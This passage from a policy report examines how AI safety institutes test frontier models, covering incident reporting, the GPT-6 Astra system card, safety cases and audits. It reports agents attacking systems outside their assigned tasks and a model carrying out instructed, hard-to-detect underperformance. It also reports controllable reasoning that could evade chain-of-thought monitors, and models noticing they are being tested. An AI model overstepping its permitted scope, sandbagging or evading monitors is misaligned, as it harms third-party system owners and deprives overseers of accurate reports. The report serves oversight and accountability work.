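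"Satisfied" is a weak standard because it depends on how much risk the leaders will accept. An executive whose company is late with a release may be satisfied sooner than the people whose systems an agent could attack. The seventh practice helps a little. After an incident, the organisation should record its decision to restart and the remaining risk it accepted, so a court or regulator could later see what its leaders knew.

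One assessment may cover several runs. This saves work when a team repeats a test a hundred times, but the assessment can go out of date, as AISI's judgement about internet access did. A sensible organisation would write a new assessment whenever it changed the model, the task or the agent's access.

### Who hears about an incident

The agencies ask organisations to report to four groups:

- Affected parties should receive notice even if the agent only passed through their systems on the way to another target. The organisation should also share timelines and transcripts with their security staff.
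- CISA and law enforcement should receive whatever existing law requires.
- The US centre and the NSA should receive voluntary reports on control incidents and near-misses, including an explanation of what the agent did outside its task.
- The public should receive details where appropriate, as early as feasible.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, nevertheless argues that the advice leaves victims dangerously exposed. The advice asks testers to warn victims, but it is voluntary, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The two organisations that had not noticed Anthropic's models might never have found out if the company had kept quiet. The victim in the Medicare incident waited 83 days to be told.

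Concern about lawsuits could also lead companies to share less. The National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. It advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, which can keep the findings out of court. A company that follows this advice may hesitate to give its transcripts to a victim who could sue.

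If the US centre collects voluntary reports of near-misses but publishes no lessons from them, other testers could repeat the same mistakes. Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its model assessments, according to the Associated Press.

Parts of the advice may become more established. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its main guide to handling cybersecurity incidents and may add a section on AI misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. A bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

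### Australia's advice for the people who approve tests

*Securing AI testing environments* appeared on 12 November 2026 on the website of the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and intelligence agency. It is mainly for chief information security officers and other senior leaders who authorise tests of AI models' cyber abilities, and also for technical teams. A typical reader would work at an organisation such as a bank that wants an AI agent to help defend its network.

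The guidance covers tests in which a model can run code or use tools, passwords or networks, and tests with reduced safeguards. It asks organisations to:

- work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access
- give the agent only limited permissions
- rehearse an emergency shutdown
- fix weaknesses and use the lessons in later tests

The Australian warning also advises against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI listed the lack of explicit prohibitions among the causes of its incident, but this advice suggests that better instructions would not have been enough. Because the warning focuses on cyber testing, it leaves out agents with ordinary research tasks, like the one in the Medicare incident.

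| | AISI's new procedure | American practices | Australian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | AISI's own evaluators, and others who want to learn from them | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Leaders and technical teams that test AI for cyber work |
| Status | AISI's own commitments | Voluntary | Guidance |
| Who approves a test | AISI | The organisation's senior leaders | The organisation's senior leaders |
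| After an incident | AISI informed developers, affected parties and the public | Inform affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public | Use the lessons to improve later tests |

In all three cases, the organisation that wants to run the test also decides whether it is safe enough. This is more worrying when the organisation is a company than when it is AISI, which earns nothing from a release, but AISI also misjudged the risk.

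### What a safer test may miss

AISI gave its agents open internet access because a skilled human attacker would have it. Without it, an agent might fail only because it could not download a tool, and testers could underestimate what the model can do. AISI hopes that more selective network controls, which it already used in all its other evaluations, will keep its cyber tests realistic.

New test conditions also make it harder to compare models over time. Suppose that, over many runs, an older model completed an attack 60% of the time with open access, and a newer one completes it 55% of the time under the tighter rules. The newer model looks slightly weaker, but if the older model manages only 45% when retested under the new rules, the newer one is 10 percentage points better. AISI would need to repeat some old tests under the new rules before drawing conclusions about progress.

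Stopping runs during monitoring also makes success rates harder to interpret. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, fails in five, and staff stop the other two because it went out of bounds, its success rate could be reported as 30% of all runs or 38% of completed runs. It would have been 50% if the two stopped runs had succeeded. A test record should therefore list stopped runs separately.

A simulation can safely show how far an agent would go. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But a model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation. In August AISI still could not say when its agents had understood that they were taking real-world action, so it is hard to know whether the simulated results would hold outside the simulation.

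Some of the new rules should make results more accurate. Checking tasks beforehand, for example, could catch faults like the wrong file name in the Network's 2025 exercise. SC Media's commentary also argues that every evaluation should leave a record of its configuration. An evaluator that discovered a fault three months later could then identify the affected runs, correct their scores, and warn anyone the agents might have harmed.

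AISI's highest-risk cyber tests were still on hold when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol came out on 22 September, so AISI could not have run them on either model before release, even with full access.

Developers may now set their own limits. OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside evaluators' requests for internet access or lower safeguards, and of the conditions for stopping a test. It said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation. Developers have good reason to ask how a tester will contain their models, but a cautious developer could refuse to lower safeguards and block a test that the institute considers safe.

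## What AI companies do with the institutes' tests and templates

Companies do not have to act on an institute's findings or publish them, but the institutes can still influence companies in four ways. A company may fix a fault before release, report the institute's findings in its system card, use shared tools such as Inspect, or argue that its model is safe using a format the institutes helped to develop. Repairs protect users most directly, but outsiders seldom hear about them. A company can also report a finding in a public system card without acting on it.

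### Two flaws fixed in a day

The clearest example of companies fixing flaws that institutes found comes from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic worked with AISI and the US centre. AISI published its account on 13 September 2025. OpenAI said that the American testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for users, and that it fixed both within one business day. AISI focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic gave no comparable count, but said that one finding led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single weakness.

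The one-day figure covers only the two American findings. A company could fix its two easiest faults in a day, leave harder ones for months, and still report the quick fixes accurately. Ordinary software flaws are often quicker to fix than weaknesses in a model's safeguards, because engineers can rewrite faulty code, while a trained filter may need new examples, retraining and a check that it does not block honest users.

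All these accounts come from the companies and institutes involved. They agree on the main points, and a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product, so the repairs probably happened. It is harder to know how many reported flaws remained or whether any came back. A short public record could settle this without describing an attack. It would list when each flaw was reported and repaired, and whether the people who found it had tested the repair.

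Continuing to test for a known weakness can help make a repair last. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it with previously known jailbreaks and found no material regressions, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI does not say who discovered those jailbreaks. If they include the weaknesses the UK's AISI reported in 2025, the institute's work is still helping to protect users of newer models.

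### Outside tests in the Astra system card

OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026. Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The table lists the main outside tests and any change that OpenAI attributes to them.

| Tester | Subject | Access or conditions | Stated result | Stated change |
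|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Attacks outside the assigned task | Simulated network and tools | 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 with an explicit limit | None |
| AISI | Sabotage of AI safety research | Simulated AI company | No unprompted sabotage | None |
| AISI | Abilities that could help a model evade monitoring | Four tests without agents, in limited time | Such abilities had greatly increased | None |
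| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days, two with visible reasoning | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test | None |
| Irregular | Cyber capability | Test environments without public internet | Solved 86 of 226 challenges in one test suite | Irregular is reporting the software flaws that Astra found |
| SecureBio | Biological capability and safeguards | Several versions, including a "helpful only" one | The protected version refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse | None |
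| Four private firms | Jailbreaks | Feedback on which safeguard blocked a request | None that met OpenAI's severity criteria | None |

OpenAI reports exactly how long Apollo had the model, but says only that AISI's time for the monitoring tests was limited, and does not give the dates of AISI's tests. A company decides how much to put in a system card, whereas the Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice must describe outside evaluators' access and resources.

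The card's main text includes no test by the US centre, though the centre may have tested Astra privately, since its agreements allow classified work. OpenAI also names no government institute among the jailbreak testers, although AISI's red team has broken ChatGPT's safeguards in the past. OpenAI's own automated searches found the new jailbreaks that it says it dealt with before Astra's release.

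### A finding that OpenAI's own test missed

AISI designed its first test after models had attacked real open-source software projects. Astra received a difficult cybersecurity task in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated the tools and network, so Astra could not reach a real system. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked software projects outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

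These rates are 12% and 0.4%, with 95% intervals of about 9–15% and 0.05–1.4%. The difference is too large to be explained by chance, so anyone who runs cyber agents has good reason to state the limits explicitly. Even at the lower rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks would expect about 40 violations.

Other figures from the same test are harder to interpret because OpenAI does not make clear which runs they refer to. Astra asked the user for permission 81% of the time, and 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and AISI was still investigating how much this affected its behaviour.

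OpenAI got a reassuring result from its most similar test, in which it gave its models very hard hacking challenges and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims, as one of its seven points, that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, but none of the seven mentions AISI's finding.

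OpenAI's claim about scope seems to conflict with AISI's 28 September comparison, in which Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI's test covered two planted services and AISI's covered a simulated internet. A model may have learned to leave suspicious test equipment alone without learning to respect limits in general. OpenAI warned that its test provided limited evidence about other tasks.

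The card's summary of AISI's work does not include the comparison with older models. AISI may not have finished it by 3 September. On 29 September, the day after AISI published the comparison, OpenAI updated the card to cover a new product but did not add the comparison. Someone who read only the card would learn that Astra had attacked outside targets, but not that AISI found it worse than older models in this respect.

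This is a good argument for institutes to publish their own reports, which let readers see what a company's account has left out. They did so for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and in November 2025 AISI published lessons from its alignment tests of three Claude models, including an early snapshot of Opus 4.5.

### When an institute confirms bad news

OpenAI did include some of AISI's unfavourable findings. Companies look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. AISI found that without written reasoning, Astra had a 50% chance of solving maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with about 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also control its written reasoning better, following instructions about it in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

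AISI concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring. It did not test whether Astra would do so, because it could not complete the tests with agents. It also warned that some of the maths problems might have been in the training data, which would inflate the 31-minute estimate.

OpenAI cited AISI's estimate alongside its own finding that Astra had become harder to monitor. AISI's work therefore supported a conclusion that the company had commercial reasons to avoid. But OpenAI does not report responding to AISI's separate finding that summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from up to 80% of long simulated cyber runs. AISI planned to use such summaries to monitor its own cyber tests, so their absence could make future tests less safe.

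OpenAI's experiments also raise doubts about capability tests in general. The company told Astra to answer some questions about dangerous knowledge wrongly and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such underperformance reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the result does not mean that it hides its abilities without being told to.

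Good behaviour is also hard to interpret when a model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo found that 41.1% of Astra's samples mentioned being evaluated at one reasoning setting, and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo therefore considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about its real tendencies. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, suggests that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

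### How far to trust a system card

Much of the Astra card matches practices that NIST recommends in its draft guidance, including margins of error and warnings about leaked test questions. For example, the card gives Astra's score on 60 questions about practical biological knowledge as 63% by the ordinary count and 90% with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI says it counted refusals this way in earlier cards too, and it does not credit NIST, so the similarity does not show that the company adopted the guidance.

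OpenAI has also changed the card since publishing it. On 9 September it expanded its warnings about what the alignment tests could establish and removed a comparison chart. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had configured the tests wrongly. OpenAI keeps a public log of these changes, but people who cite the card should still give the date of the version they used.

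It is harder to tell whether an institute's findings affected the release. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after its own assessment that the model might reach the Critical level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The article does not link the delay to an institute's test.

Political pressure has had a more visible effect on releases. In June the US administration asked OpenAI to restrict another model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company planned a limited rollout but that this was not its "preferred long term model" for releases. An institute may have influenced either decision privately, but the public accounts do not show it.

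### Tools that move in both directions

Shared tools are easier to trace than private advice because developers can see what a program is built on. Anthropic built the original Petri, a tool for testing how models behave in simulated situations, on AISI's Inspect framework and released it in 2025. AISI then used an internal version of Inspect Petri for the Astra attack simulations, which tested a model from one of Anthropic's competitors.

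When companies and institutes use the same simulation software, they save work and make it easier for others to repeat a test, but they could also share the same mistake. If the software gives unrealistic replies, a model might recognise the simulation whether a company or an institute is running it. Testers would need different simulations to find out whether agreement between their results comes from the model's behaviour or the shared software.

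The Astra card describes many of OpenAI's tests as running in Codex, the company's own software for coding agents, but it does not show how widely OpenAI itself uses Inspect.

### Why OpenAI turned to safety cases

OpenAI introduced safety cases for training in September 2026 and staged reviews in November. In a safety case for training, a company must explain why it is acceptable to develop a model, before anyone decides whether to release it. Staged reviews let a company reconsider that judgement as the model changes.

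The timing suggests that an accident was the main reason. AISI announced its work on safety cases in August 2024 and had published several templates by May 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that incident and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was tightening network access and permissions, and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

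AISI may still have influenced the form of OpenAI's argument. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes likely attackers, the safeguards against them and the evidence that those safeguards work. Its safety advisers and the leaders who approved the release drew on a longer internal report. AISI's 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards have similar parts. But any careful account of a safeguard would probably include them, so the resemblance is weak evidence of AISI's influence.

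OpenAI could also have taken the idea from older safety-critical industries, or from METR, which had proposed a related company policy before AISI existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first pilot of such a policy to September 2023, two months before the British government announced AISI.

The evidence would be much stronger if one of OpenAI's safety cases cited AISI's template, or if there were a record of AISI reviewing a draft. AISI and OpenAI may also have had informal contact. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, the kind of safeguard that OpenAI expanded that summer. If OpenAI was among those companies, AISI's advice could have affected the new monitoring, even though the Hugging Face attack made it urgent.

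AISI's measurements may turn out to be more useful to OpenAI than its templates. Suppose OpenAI argues that a training run is safe because staff would notice a misbehaving agent and stop it. The Astra card contains evidence for and against this:

- When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that saw its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack.
- When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on coding tasks and avoid detection, the first layer of its regular monitoring caught about 2% of cases.
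- AISI found that Astra could solve much harder problems without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to read.

The argument would therefore be fairly strong for an obvious attack and weak for quiet underperformance. A developer could use AISI's result to correct its safety case, no matter which template it followed.

Staged reviews make sense for a similar reason. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, so a single review at the start could have missed the problem. The company says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not published the limit, so outsiders cannot check whether a later review enforced it.

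### Evaluators inside the company

Some companies now promote closer outside scrutiny as an alternative to short tests before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These evaluators would work inside a company and follow its models over time. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

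Embedded evaluators could fill gaps left by the Astra tests. With several weeks of access, they might complete the agent tests that AISI could not finish. They could also compare versions of a model during training and check whether a finding reached the people who approved the model's release.

The evaluators' independence would depend on the terms of their agreement with the company. If the company pays them, chooses which meetings they attend and approves everything they publish, they may see a lot but be able to tell the public little. An institute that visits for three days and publishes freely could be more useful to outsiders. A good agreement would protect the evaluators' right to report serious concerns and prevent the company from replacing them over an unwelcome finding.

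The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is broader but also voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could satisfy the wording by having an auditor check its procedures without testing a model.

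OpenAI says it wants binding rules as well. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and promises that OpenAI will keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts. Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs, so this is a lobbying position. National rules might protect the public, but they could also spare OpenAI from following different rules in each state.

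### Whose standards an auditor would use

Audits are also entering state law, through SB 315 in Illinois and California's registry of AI auditors. Most of the institutes' work involves testing what a model does, while an auditor usually checks a company's records and conduct against agreed criteria. Requiring companies to hire an auditor, or listing approved ones, does not by itself determine how safe a model has to be.

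An auditor examining AISI's finding that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs would ask a different question depending on the standard.

| Standard | What the auditor could check | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own safety framework | Whether the company followed its promised review process | Whether its limits were strict enough |
| ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation | Whether staff had a working process for handling the risk | How often a model may overstep its limits |
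| NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks | Whether the test report included its settings and uncertainty | Whether a 12% rate was acceptable |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Whether the company justified the remaining risk | Whether another company would have to use the same limit |

A review will most likely start from the company's own framework, because it contains the most specific promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covers the company's duties under both Californian and EU law, and OpenAI says that emerging standards, including ISO 42001, informed its approach. One document could therefore serve several regulators and auditors. That would save a lot of work, but the company under review would set much of the standard.

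Auditors could still find serious failures, such as a company ignoring a warning, releasing a model before its review was complete or leaving an unfavourable test out of its records. They would find it much harder to fault a company that followed every step of a weak framework.

The institutes' methods would have more influence if a law, a contract or a company's framework required them. An auditor could then insist on a minimum number of runs, a reported computing budget and an independent check of transcripts. Someone would still have to decide whether 60 attacks in 499 simulations, or 2 in 500, should stop a release.
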